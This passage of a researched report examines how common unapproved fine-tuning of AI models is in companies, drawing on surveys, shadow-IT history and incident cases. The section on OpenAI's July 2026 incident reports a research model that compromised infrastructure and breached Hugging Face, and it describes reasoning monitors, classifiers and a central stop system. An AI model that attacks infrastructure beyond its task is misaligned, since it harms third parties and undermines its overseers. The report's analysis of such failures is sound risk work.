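The trend may already be reversing. The research company Forrester argues in *The Market Is Finally Making Fine-Tuned Models Happen* that better open-weight models and tools have made fine-tuning practical for many more companies, but it still calls new releases "a relative trickle across most enterprises". Its examples include the insurer Travelers, which announced its own model to support underwriting analysis and research. Companies have presumably approved the models they announce. Such projects show that insurers have uses for fine-tuned models, but not how many smaller, unannounced ones exist.

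### Why published shares run from 11% to 79%

Keenable's *There is no single open-vs-proprietary share*, an automatically generated compilation, lists market shares for open-weight models ranging from 11% to 79% and attributes the spread to differences in what each publisher counted. Spending figures go below 11%.

Measures of open-weight model use can differ widely and all be correct, because they count different things. An insurer might have twenty AI projects, two of which use an open-weight model. A survey of organizations would count the insurer as a user of open models. A survey of workloads would count two open projects and eighteen closed ones, an open share of 10%. If those two projects sort millions of scanned documents, they might process half of the insurer's tokens. If open-weight models are cheap to run, the same projects might still make up only 5% of its AI bill.

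| What the figure counts | Open share | Period | Source and its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who use at least one open model | 79% | May 2026 | SlashData, working with Mozilla, which promotes open models |
| Companies using language models that chose at least one open model | 76% | February 2023 – March 2024 | Databricks, a platform vendor, as listed by Keenable |
| Organizations that use at least one open model | 63% | Around January 2025 | McKinsey, working with two foundations |
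| Tokens passing through Vercel's gateway | 29% | June 2026 | Vercel, which sells the gateway |
| Enterprise usage, with open and closed adding up to 100% | 11% | Late 2025 | Menlo Ventures, an investor, as listed by Keenable |
| Spending through Vercel's gateway | Under 4% | June 2026 | Vercel |

Vercel's gateway is a service that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies. It shows the effect of the measure most clearly, because the tokens and the spending come from the same customers in the same month. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) adds that about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production that June. Anthropic's models handled 32% of the tokens and took 61% of the spending. From these shares, an average Anthropic token cost at least

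(61 / 32) / (4 / 29) ≈ 14

times as much as an average open-weight token. With a price difference of that size, token shares and spending shares can't be close.

Usage also changes quickly. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that the open-weight share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The figures cover only one vendor's customers, and a few heavy users who switched models could account for much of the rise.

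Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, says that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialized on customers' own data, according to Constellation Research. Fireworks sells this kind of specialization, so it has an interest in making it look normal. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how many customers use specialized models. If only one customer in 100 used a specialized model, but that customer generated 95% of the traffic, the figure would still be 95%.

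The claim also concerns hosted models, which are the easiest to trace. The claims team's model sends no requests through Fireworks or Vercel, so it would not appear in any count of tokens or spending. Surveys that count users are more relevant to unsanctioned fine-tuning than market shares are, because a person can do it with a single model.

### How much AI use is unapproved

The largest study of unapproved use is a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that 58% of employees in the survey regularly used AI tools for work. Free public tools were more common (70%) than tools the employer provided (42%). The survey also found that 44% had used AI in ways that violated their organization's policies and that 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

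The 44% would count an employee who pastes a confidential memo into a chatbot and one who fine-tunes a model on customer files, without distinguishing between them. If the study put the question only to the 58% who regularly use AI at work, the share of all employees would be about a quarter (0.58 × 0.44 = 0.26).

Self-reports could be wrong because some people won't admit to breaking a rule, even in a survey, and others don't know the rules well enough to realize they broke one. Questions about policy violations can also miss unapproved use. If the insurer's AI policy covers only chatbots, the claims team can fine-tune a model that nobody has approved and truthfully answer that it has followed the policy.

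The 61% who avoided revealing their AI use may not have broken any rules. An employee may keep quiet about a permitted tool to get full credit for a report. In a 2024 study of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which Canale and Soulis also cite, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. That seems to reflect concern about reputation more than fear of being caught breaking rules. The same study found that 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. Writers often treat this figure as a measure of shadow AI, although some employers allow employees to bring their own tools.

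IBM's 2025 study of data breaches is the usual source for the cost of shadow AI. It covered only organizations that had suffered a breach. One in five of them reported a breach involving shadow AI, and those with high levels of shadow AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach. Canale and Soulis mention in their introduction that all the organizations had been breached, but later write that "one organisation in five suffered a breach due to shadow AI", which is a much stronger claim about organizations in general. Shadow AI may not have caused the extra $670,000, since a company that can't control which chatbots its staff use may have other weaknesses that make breaches expensive.

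Only 37% of the organizations in IBM's study had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. In many of the others, employees may have had no one to ask for approval.

### Interviews at 27 infrastructure operators

Survey answers rarely show what people did with the AI. The best source on that is *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian organizations between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the organizations supply water and sewerage services, ten supply energy and seven run communications networks. Most interviewees were executives or senior managers, and each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes.

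Participants reported shadow AI at all but one of the organizations, which said it had blocked unapproved tools early. One participant estimated that close to 80 or 90% of people used shadow AI, and another admitted using it to prepare a technical report. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations and summarize reports. ChatGPT was the most common tool, and some developers used Claude for coding. Employees often kept using such tools after their employer provided an approved one, usually Microsoft Copilot.

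Very little of this resembles fine-tuning, and the published account describes no case in which somebody retrained a model. "It's just chat," one participant said, adding that nobody was building giant language models in secret. Others said they saw no unapproved *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The closest cases were at a few organizations where employees had built systems for *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which find relevant documents and give them to a model along with the question, without changing the model's weights. One participant described developers who installed tools or started up models before asking for approval, and another mentioned administrators who "can install anything".

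None of the participants brought up retrained models, which is evidence against assuming that unapproved fine-tuning is common just because shadow AI is. The interviewers asked broadly about informal AI use, and participants were willing to discuss embarrassing matters, including a privacy breach. Some knew about home-made RAG systems, which take more skill than using a chatbot. If retrained models had been a familiar problem, somebody would probably have mentioned them.

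These managers' silence is weaker evidence if they were unlikely to have known. Many of their organizations watched for shadow AI with software that detects connections to public AI services or sensitive data leaving the company. At one organization, it raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. This kind of monitoring could miss a model that runs on a workstation, because the model doesn't have to send any data out. One participant said management learned of the RAG systems only when their makers wanted to share them with the rest of the organization. Management might never learn of a model that a claims team was happy to keep to itself.

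A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine that the researchers had picked the 27 organizations at random, that a share p of all organizations had unsanctioned fine-tuning, and that the managers knew of a share d of the cases. The chance that none of the 27 would report a case is

(1 − p × d)²⁷.

If managers always knew (d = 1), this chance would drop to 5% at p = 10.5%, and shares well above a tenth would be hard to reconcile with the interviews. But if managers knew of only one case in five (d = 0.2), the chance would not drop to 5% until p reached about 52%, so the interviews would rule out very little.

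The real limits are looser than this because Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and didn't aim for a representative sample. They acknowledge that senior leaders may not see highly localized practices. Only two of the organizations had more than 5,000 employees, and utilities may have fewer data specialists than banks or insurers. Their threat model does include technically capable staff who deploy local models outside the approval process, a category that would cover unsanctioned fine-tuning if it occurs.

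### Why the percentages can't be multiplied

It is tempting to combine the surveys. About 40% of developers run an open model in production and 44% of employees break AI policies, so one might multiply the two:

0.40 × 0.44 = 0.18

and announce that 18% of developers run open-weight models against policy, or even that 18% of companies have unsanctioned fine-tuning. Neither conclusion follows.

Multiplying two rates gives the share of people to whom both apply only if the second rate holds within the group that the first one describes. In symbols,

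P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The 51% in SlashData's survey has this form because it is the production rate among users of open models, but the 44% comes from a different survey of employees in all kinds of jobs. Nobody knows the equivalent rate among developers who run open models in production. It could well be lower, because a production system usually needs a server, a budget and someone's approval.

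Even if both rates came from the same group of developers, the overlap could be anywhere from zero, if none of those with an open model in production had broken a policy, to 40%, if all of them had. An exact figure for the overlap still would not measure unapproved fine-tuning, because it would include a developer who runs an approved, unmodified model at work and once pasted a confidential memo into ChatGPT.

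A valid estimate would need the share of people who fine-tune, F, and the share of those who do so without approval, U:

P(F and U) = P(F) × P(U given F).

The 17% from Notion's survey could serve as a rough estimate of the share who fine-tune open-weight models, at least among people who build with AI at small companies. The share of those fine-tuners who lack approval is unknown. If it were 5%, just under 1% of respondents would be fine-tuning without approval, and if it were half, 8.5% would be. No published survey gives a reason to prefer either figure.

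Going from people to organizations raises another difficulty. Suppose that 1% of developers have an unsanctioned fine-tuned model, and that they are spread evenly across companies. A company with 200 developers would then have at least one such model with probability

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87.

In reality, the cases would probably cluster in certain companies and teams, which would lower this figure. The example still shows that a practice can be rare among developers but common among large employers, so the same situation could be reported as "1% of developers" or "87% of companies".

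### Questions that would measure it

A survey could fill much of this gap with a few additional questions. They should describe what people did in plain terms, because many people who load an adapter don't think of it as fine-tuning, and words like "unsanctioned" invite denial. They should also concern one particular model, since answers about specific events are usually more reliable than answers about habits. For employees, the following would do:

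1. In the past 12 months, have you or your team trained an AI language model further for your work, so that its weights changed or you obtained a new adapter file? Writing instructions or giving the model documents to consult doesn't count.
2. In the past 12 months, have you used for work an adapter or a modified model that somebody outside your organization made? If so, what was its full name, and where did you get it?
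3. Think of the most recent of these models. Where did the training run: on a provider's fine-tuning service, on rented cloud processors, on a company server, on a work computer, on a personal computer, or somewhere you don't know about?
4. Before you first used the model for real work, did a person responsible for approving AI models approve this version? Possible answers: yes; only afterwards; I asked but got no answer; no; nobody here has that responsibility; I don't know.
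5. Does your organization keep a list of its AI models, and is this version on it?
6. After the training, did anyone test whether the model still refuses requests that it should refuse?
7. Which of these can the model do: read customer records, send messages, change files, approve payments, or none of them?
8. Do you or your colleagues still use it?

Question 4 matters most because it separates people who bypassed an approver from people who had none. Someone who answers "no" to it and says in question 5 that the model isn't on the list has done unsanctioned fine-tuning in the full sense. Questions 6 and 7 would show how many of these models are likely to matter, since an untested model is a bigger worry if it can send letters than if it only drafts them.

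The same survey should go to whoever keeps the model inventory in each organization, with one question about how many fine-tuned models and adapters the organization runs. The difference between this number and the staff's answers would directly measure how many of them the organization doesn't know about.

The sample wouldn't have to be enormous. If 17% of 1,494 developers fine-tune open-weight models, about 254 people would answer question 4 about one of them. Suppose that 20% of those people report no approval. The usual 95% margin of error is

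1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 254) = 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a rare lapse from a routine one, and the next Mozilla survey could achieve it with one more page, if its developers fine-tune as often as Notion's respondents.

Dishonest answers are harder to deal with. Researchers sometimes protect respondents with a *list experiment*. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements apply to them, so individual answers don't reveal who did the sensitive thing. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who did. With 747 people in each half and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be around 10 percentage points, too large to detect a practice that involves 1% or 2% of developers.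 Direct questions in an anonymous survey that the employer doesn't run are probably the better choice, particularly as most well-meaning teams have little reason to lie.

Question 2 will produce undercounts even if people answer honestly, because an employee may believe that a repackaged copy is the original. Researchers could correct some of these answers by asking for the model's full name and download page, but not those from people who received the file from a colleague.

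## Reported incidents of unapproved or poorly covered model changes

No public report appears to document harm at a company from a model that someone there fine-tuned without approval. The closest reported cases involve a chatbot's instructions, sabotage, an approved product whose origin was not disclosed, and approved research models that a developer's safeguards didn't fully cover.

Unapproved use of AI has caused documented harm in other ways. On May 5, 2026, Community Bank in Pennsylvania discovered that an unauthorized AI application had exposed sensitive customer information. Its parent company disclosed this in a Form 8-K, which US-listed companies use to tell investors about important events. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the filing was apparently the first about unauthorized AI use, and the person responsible was presumably an employee. In a better-known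 case from 2023, recorded in the OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), Samsung engineers uploaded confidential documents and source code to ChatGPT.

Nobody changed a model in either case. The harm came from sending data to an outside service. The insurer's claims team avoids this by training on its own machine, but its model could still put one customer's details in a letter to another.

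### The change to Grok's instructions

For a few hours on May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that one of the questions came from a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each question. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

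xAI already required a review of prompt changes. It admitted that the person had got around this process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the change and promised further checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, as SpaceDaily reported. It didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), so it had about three months' warning that its controls were weak.

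The Grok incident is the nearest public example of someone inside a company changing a model's behavior without approval. But the change was to the model's instructions, not its weights, so xAI could undo it by restoring the old text. Users also noticed the problem within hours because it appeared in Grok's public replies. The claims team's model has only a handful of users, and they like the letters it writes, so a problem there could go unnoticed for longer.

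xAI's remedies would transfer only partly to fine-tuning. Publishing a prompt is a useful check because anyone can read it and object. An adapter consists of millions of numbers, and a reviewer can't tell from reading them whether the model will still refuse a harmful request.

### Sabotage and deletion

In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern belonged to the company's advertising technology team. In a statement quoted by Futurism, ByteDance said the interference affected one of that team's research projects but not its commercial projects, online business or large models.

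The size of the loss is uncertain. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) puts the damage at $10 million. ByteDance said online claims of millions of dollars in losses and more than 8,000 affected graphics processors were exaggerated. It doesn't appear to have said publicly which control failed or how it caught the intern. TechNode (2024) saw the case as a sign of weak security around model training, when technology companies often give interns critical roles.

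In a more recent case in Beijing, an engineer erased 89 terabytes of AI models and training data to free up server space for personal use, which crippled the company's AI research. A court sent the engineer to prison and ordered damages, according to the OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026).

Both cases show that one person with ordinary working access can do serious damage to a company's models, but neither involved an employee making and using an unapproved model. Sabotage and deletion break something colleagues need, so somebody is likely to investigate, whereas fine-tuning with an adapter leaves the original model intact and gives the team a working tool. Storage use wouldn't reveal it either, since 89 terabytes would hold about 2.6 million adapters of 34 megabytes each.

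### A coding model with an undisclosed base

In March 2026, Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Its announcement did not mention that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer known as Fynn found an internal identifier referring to Kimi in a response from Cursor's service and posted it on X, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

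Cursor then confirmed the connection. Its vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). Co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about the origins of future models.

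Robinson meant to show how much of the work was Cursor's. The same figures also put Composer 2 far above the European Commission's one-third threshold for modifiers. Cursor's share was

75% / 25% = 3

times the original's, or nine times the threshold.

This fine-tuning was sanctioned. Cursor's management obviously approved its own flagship model, and Moonshot said that Cursor was authorized to use Kimi under a commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks. The reports don't describe any harm. But there was no accurate public record of the model's lineage. Even a careful customer would have listed Cursor as the origin of Composer 2 in its model inventory and had no reason to look up Kimi's safety tests. Those results might not have applied after so much further training, but a customer that knew the lineage would at least have known what to ask.

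Cursor has since become more open. It also built Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, from Kimi's weights, following a training recipe it had published for Composer 2. But it still hasn't disclosed the additional training data, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### Safeguards that didn't cover OpenAI's internal models

During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI had a serious security incident that also affected Hugging Face. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had approved the tests and chosen to run them with reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do.

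In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI later described the gaps in its safeguards. The test environment lacked the standard instructions, safety classifiers and automatic reviewer of proposed actions that normally apply when customers use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's software for monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of trouble covered many major training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests.

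OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. It also found that using the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests more than 100-fold. Written instructions had a similarly large effect in the audio experiments by Roh and colleagues.

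People were also slow to connect what they knew. One internal team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage on July 5 didn't understand their significance. A security alert on July 19 finally led to the discovery.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate problem with a model for long-running tasks that the company had approved for limited internal use. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, then restored it with new tests and closer monitoring.

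On November 18, OpenAI set out stricter rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Before staff get access, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The company now monitors all internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

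The review before staff use matters because employees then run the model outside the isolated research environment, with access to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. At that stage OpenAI applies the same cyberattack and biological weapons classifiers as in its public products. It also generally requires an automatic reviewer to check risky actions when staff use its coding tool. These details come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

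The same report describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the servers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers building a stop function into each program. An insurer could copy this design for models on its shared servers, but it wouldn't stop a model running on the claims team's workstation.

OpenAI knew that its research model existed, where it ran and who was responsible for it, so it could close much of the gap by extending existing monitors to more of its systems. The insurer would first have to find its model. OpenAI's rules are for its most capable models, so they probably wouldn't cover a small open-weight model that an employee fine-tuned on a laptop.

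### Why few reports don't mean few events

If the claims team's model puts one customer's medical history in a letter to another, the insurer's privacy officer will probably record a misdirected letter. If the officer asks whether AI was involved, the IT department can run the same request through the approved model. That model may produce a good letter, and the obvious conclusion would then be that a clerk made a mistake.

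To find the real cause, someone would need a record of which weights produced the letter. They would also need to run the same request through both the original and the fine-tuned model, preferably several times, because the original might have made the same mistake. If the team has since replaced the adapter, this comparison may be impossible. OpenAI had extensive logs and a security team, and it still took weeks to connect the early signs with the later incident.

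Even a company that finds the cause of an incident may not have to publish it. Community Bank's case became public because it exposed customer information, and a company can report such an exposure without explaining how somebody trained a model. State laws on frontier AI place their duties on developers. A recent Illinois bill would also require developers to report critical safety failures within 72 hours and undergo yearly outside audits, according to CPO Magazine. OpenAI's own policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

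Incident databases can't make up for this silence, because they depend largely on press coverage. The OECD's monitor sorts news articles into incidents, hazards and background information. The articles grouped under OECD's *Enterprise Use of Generative AI Tools Raises Data Security Risks* (2025) include one about career paths, which the monitor classified as background. The monitor also has an entry for Samsung's 2023 leak dated June 2026, so anyone counting entries by date would mistake new coverage for a new incident.

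Lawyers who write about the subject sometimes use imagined examples. An August 2026 article in Bloomberg Law describes an intern who asks an internal AI tool about the company's strategy and receives a list of acquisition targets taken from board minutes. The article warns about training models on internal data, among other risks. The lack of public cases may explain the use of a hypothetical, but lawyers also can't publish what clients tell them in confidence.

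The reported cases came to light for reasons that mostly wouldn't apply to an office adapter. Grok and Composer 2 had many outside users. ByteDance made its statement in October, about two months after it dismissed the intern, and only after rumors had spread online. The deletion in Beijing stopped a company's research.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the absence of reports may prove. Imagine that companies notice half of all harms from unsanctioned fine-tuning, trace a fifth of those to the retrained model, and make public one in 20 of the cases they trace. The chance that any one harm becomes public is then

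0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005.

If there had been 100 such harms, the chance of no public report would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. With 1,000 harms, it would be about 0.7%. On these assumptions, the lack of reports would be good evidence against a thousand cases but almost no evidence against a hundred. If companies kept no record of which model they had used, they would trace fewer cases, and even a thousand could go unreported.

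## What the history of shadow IT shows about finding unapproved technology

Incident reports depend on somebody noticing harm, but for more than forty years organizations have also been finding unapproved technology that had done no visible damage. They found office computers and the spreadsheets on them, then wireless equipment, then cloud services. These technologies differ from fine-tuned models, but the people who brought them in had much the same reasons as the insurer's claims team, and the traces that led to their discovery are documented.

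### Spreadsheets and office databases

In late 1981, employees at Bank of America began buying personal computers for work. The bank's data-processing budget had no money for them, so staff claimed them as office supplies, *PC* magazine reported in 1983. The following summer, the purchasing department noticed unusually large bills from Computerland, a chain of computer shops. The bank responded by creating a budget for small computers and choosing IBM's as its standard.

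Companies could find the machines through purchase records, but not what people built on them. Once a company has office software on every desk, employees can create a new spreadsheet or small database without spending money or getting approval. In a 2012 survey of 129 French IT managers by Thomas Chejfec, Excel macros (small programs inside spreadsheets) were the most common example of shadow IT, at 19%.

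Companies look for such files in two main ways. A file scan lists every file of a certain type on shared drives and workstations. It easily finds thousands of spreadsheets but can't show which ones a department depends on. An audit traces a figure in the accounts back to its source. It finds the spreadsheets that matter to the accounts but misses the rest, such as one that a team uses to assign its work.

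Others came to light by accident. *Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2020) describes an Excel-based system that helped sales staff at a reinsurance company calculate damage ratios when closing contracts. It was slow, and outside consultants held much of the knowledge behind it. The company replaced the system when moving to another version of Excel. At an IT services company, a single employee had programmed a planning database whose unreliable data contributed to serious planning failures or near-failures.

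### Wireless access points

*Shadow IT*, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's July 2023 guidance, lists wifi access points among the devices staff bring in without approval. Staff install them to get coverage, or a type of access, that the organization hasn't provided. An employee with poor reception can plug a cheap access point into a network socket, and people outside the building may then be able to reach the company's network.

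A wireless access point has to transmit to be useful, and a typical one broadcasts its identifier about ten times a second. Security staff can walk through the building with a laptop that records these broadcasts, compare the identifiers with a list of approved devices, and use signal strength to find the room an unlisted device is in. A radio survey misses any device that is unplugged that day. In a shared building, it also picks up the neighbors' equipment, so staff have to work out which unknown devices are connected to their own network. An organization can avoid some of this work by configuring its wired network to admit only devices that hold its digital certificate.

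Access points are the weakest of the three precedents for fine-tuning because an access point has to broadcast its presence to work, while the claims team's model can write letters without ever transmitting anything.

### Cloud services and the gap in the estimates

Cloud services made shadow IT much easier to get, since an employee needs only a browser and perhaps a payment card. They also made it easier to count, because each use creates a connection to an outside address that the company's network equipment can log, and a paid service usually leads to an invoice or an expense claim.

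The network company Cisco used such logs to check IT departments' estimates of how many cloud services their companies used. Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma* covers large customers in North America, Europe and Australia from January 2013 to July 2015. The IT departments estimated 51 services on average, and the logs showed 730. CIO Dive later reported new Cisco figures, an estimate of 91 and an actual count of about 1,120. Constellation Research's *Cisco Targets Shadow IT with Cloud Consumption As a Service* adds the case of CityMD, a chain of urgent care clinics in New York.

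| Where | Services IT estimated or supported | Services in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's customers, 2013–2015 | 51 (estimated) | 730 | 14 |
| Cisco's customers, later figures | 91 (estimated) | About 1,120 | 12 |
| CityMD | 15 or 20 (supported) | More than 500 | At least 25 |

There was clearly a gap, but these ratios probably exaggerate how serious it was. Cisco sold the counting service, and companies that pay for such a service may already suspect a problem. A count of services also gives a website that one employee opened once the same weight as a service that holds the whole customer database. And Cisco's post does not distinguish between the services that CIOs (chief information officers) knew about and the ones they had authorized, though the two numbers can be very different.

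Andras Cser, an analyst at Forrester, put shadow IT at closer to 30% to 40%, according to CIO Dive. The report doesn't specify what this is a percentage of. If it is the unapproved share of all services, then at the upper end the number in use would be

1 / (1 − 0.40) = 1.7

times the number approved, nowhere near 14.

Cisco's count has nevertheless come to be treated as a research finding. The main academic review of the subject, *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), examined 107 publications. Its introduction says that CIOs vastly underestimate shadow IT, citing a 2015 article from the trade site CIO.com. An article with almost the same headline, TechCentral.ie's *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015), reports Cisco's study. Canale and Soulis then present the introduction's statement as a conclusion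 of the review. The claim therefore seems to come from one vendor's network logs rather than from the 107 publications. It may still be true, but it has much less evidence behind it than its citations suggest.

Network logs were also incomplete. They did not cover employees who worked from home on their own laptops, and a log entry shows which service someone used but often not what they put into it. Free accounts left no expense claims, and paid ones could stay hidden for a while. Respondents to a survey by Kandji, a vendor of device-management software, said expense reports reveal a purchase only after the fact. Only 18% of the IT professionals in the survey said they had full visibility of the applications employees use.

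The most productive source was often simply conversation. In a survey published by Ivanti, another software vendor, 74% of respondents named internal conversations and relationships among the ways IT discovers shadow projects. Traffic monitoring came second at 51% and discovery on managed devices third at 43%, while 11% named requests for technical support. The survey covers only projects that somebody discovered, so it doesn't show that conversation uncovers most shadow projects. But it suggests that a company with no detection software can learn a good deal by asking.

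### Why people don't ask for approval

The NCSC says shadow IT is rarely malicious. Employees who struggle to do a task with the approved tools find something else that works. The agency lists causes including missing features, too little storage, no way to share data with an outside party, and a slow or ineffective request process.

The review by Klotz and colleagues, which covers work published between January 2000 and August 2018, supports the same conclusion. The percentages below are shares of the 107 publications that mention each cause, so they measure researchers' attention rather than how often each cause occurs.

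| Cause | Publications that mention it |
|---|---|
| Shortcomings of the official systems | 41% |
| Poor understanding between IT and other departments | 41% |
| Employees' own motivation and their colleagues' example | 30% |
| Slowness of the IT department | 21% |
| Expectation of lower costs | 19% |
| Missing or inadequate restrictions | 12% |
| Ignorance of the rules or the consequences | 8% |

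Although 41% of the publications name the official systems as a cause of shadow IT, only 5% discuss fixing those systems as a way to manage it. Many more discuss policies (27%) and monitoring (22%).

Some of these causes apply to fine-tuning with little change. Klotz and colleagues mention approval processes that demand extensive documentation even for small pilot projects. The claims team can train its model in an afternoon, so a form that takes a week to fill in is a strong reason not to ask for approval. The team may also see no risk to report. In one study from the review, all ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about security.

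Other employees don't know that they need permission. Another study in the review found that 80% of employees who violated IT standards didn't know they were doing so. In a third study, four of nine organizations had no IT policy that covered shadow IT. Employees are probably even less likely to know that they need permission for adapters, since a policy on "new software" doesn't obviously cover a file of numbers loaded into software the company has already approved.

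### What happened to 27 systems after discovery

Fürstenau and colleagues studied what organizations do after they find shadow systems. They conducted 35 interviews, mostly in 2015 and 2016, about 27 systems at 17 organizations in Germany and Switzerland. After discovery, the organizations ended 15 of the systems, replacing 11 and shutting down four without a replacement. The other 12 kept running. Business units kept control of eight, now with the IT department's knowledge, and IT took over four.

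Whether a shadow system survived depended largely on its quality. The survivors mostly worked well. Nearly all of the 15 discontinued systems had both technical faults, such as an outdated platform, and social ones, such as dependence on one employee or a failing supplier. One discontinued system, which routed a recycling company's trucks, ran on limited hardware, and its developer went bankrupt.

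Of the 27, eight were in wide use, and the organizations discontinued only two of those (25%), compared with 13 of the 19 smaller ones (68%). With so few cases, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference makes sense because a company can't easily remove something that many departments rely on. A claims team's adapter would be easy to withdraw in its first month and much harder after three other offices had copied it.

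In four of the replacements, the business unit and the IT department trusted each other. The employee who had programmed the planning database, for instance, helped build its successor and took charge of it. A company that wanted to replace the claims team's model would need similar help from the team, because the team knows which letters are good examples and which are embarrassing.

The study can't show how many systems are never found, because every case in it had already come to light and Fürstenau and colleagues could include only systems that people were willing to discuss. They note that discovery often follows a reorganization, a major IT overhaul or a breakdown. One set of administrators' tools surfaced when the company introduced Windows 7. Changing models similarly disrupts an adapter, which works only with the model it was trained for, so the team has to make a new one. But the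 team decides when to change models and doesn't need an IT project to do it.

### Ban, register or replace

A ban is the simplest response, but the literature is mostly skeptical of it. Klotz and colleagues conclude that a complete ban doesn't seem reasonable given the benefits of shadow IT, though a strict one may make sense for critical processes or highly regulated businesses. For AI tools, Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition left nearly as much risk as doing very little. That result depends on numbers the modelers assumed and was not observed in practice.

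Enforcement is also difficult. A September 2026 NCSC blog post on shadow AI recommends trying to reduce the practice rather than eliminate it. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, said that organizations can't hope to block connections to every AI tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. With local fine-tuning, blocking connections can stop the first download, but the claims team's model needs no connection after that. Blocking only the chatbots might make a local model more attractive.

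The second option is to let people keep what they have built if they register it. Klotz and colleagues use the term *business-managed IT* for systems that a department runs with the IT department's knowledge. Once a system is registered, the organization can apply controls that it can't apply to a hidden one, such as a risk rating, a security check or a decision to shut it down.

A register works only if people come forward, which is why NCSC recommends a no-blame approach. If a company punishes the first person who admits to having an unapproved model, the others will keep quiet. Leniency can look unfair to colleagues who waited for permission, but a company could limit this problem by offering an amnesty for past models and setting firm rules for new ones.

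Providing an approved alternative addresses the need behind shadow IT, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In one study that Klotz and colleagues cite, people who used shadow systems found the official system just as useful as people who didn't. The study's researchers concluded that improving the official system probably wouldn't stop people from using their own. Similarly, the interviews at Australian infrastructure operators showed that staff often kept using public chatbots after their employer had provided Copilot.

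For fine-tuning, the most promising approach is probably to offer an alternative that registers models automatically. The company could run an internal service that takes a team's letters, trains an adapter on an approved model, tests whether the resulting model still refuses harmful requests, and adds it to the inventory. If this took less effort than setting up a workstation, most well-meaning teams would have little reason to avoid it. The company could then limit its ban to, for example, untested models that can read customer records or approve payments.

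Little hard evidence supports any ranking of the three options. Of the 107 publications in the review, 45 were case or interview studies and 22 had no empirical data. The publications give good reasons to prefer registration and alternatives over a general ban, but they don't measure how much unapproved technology remains under each option.

### Model inventories at banks

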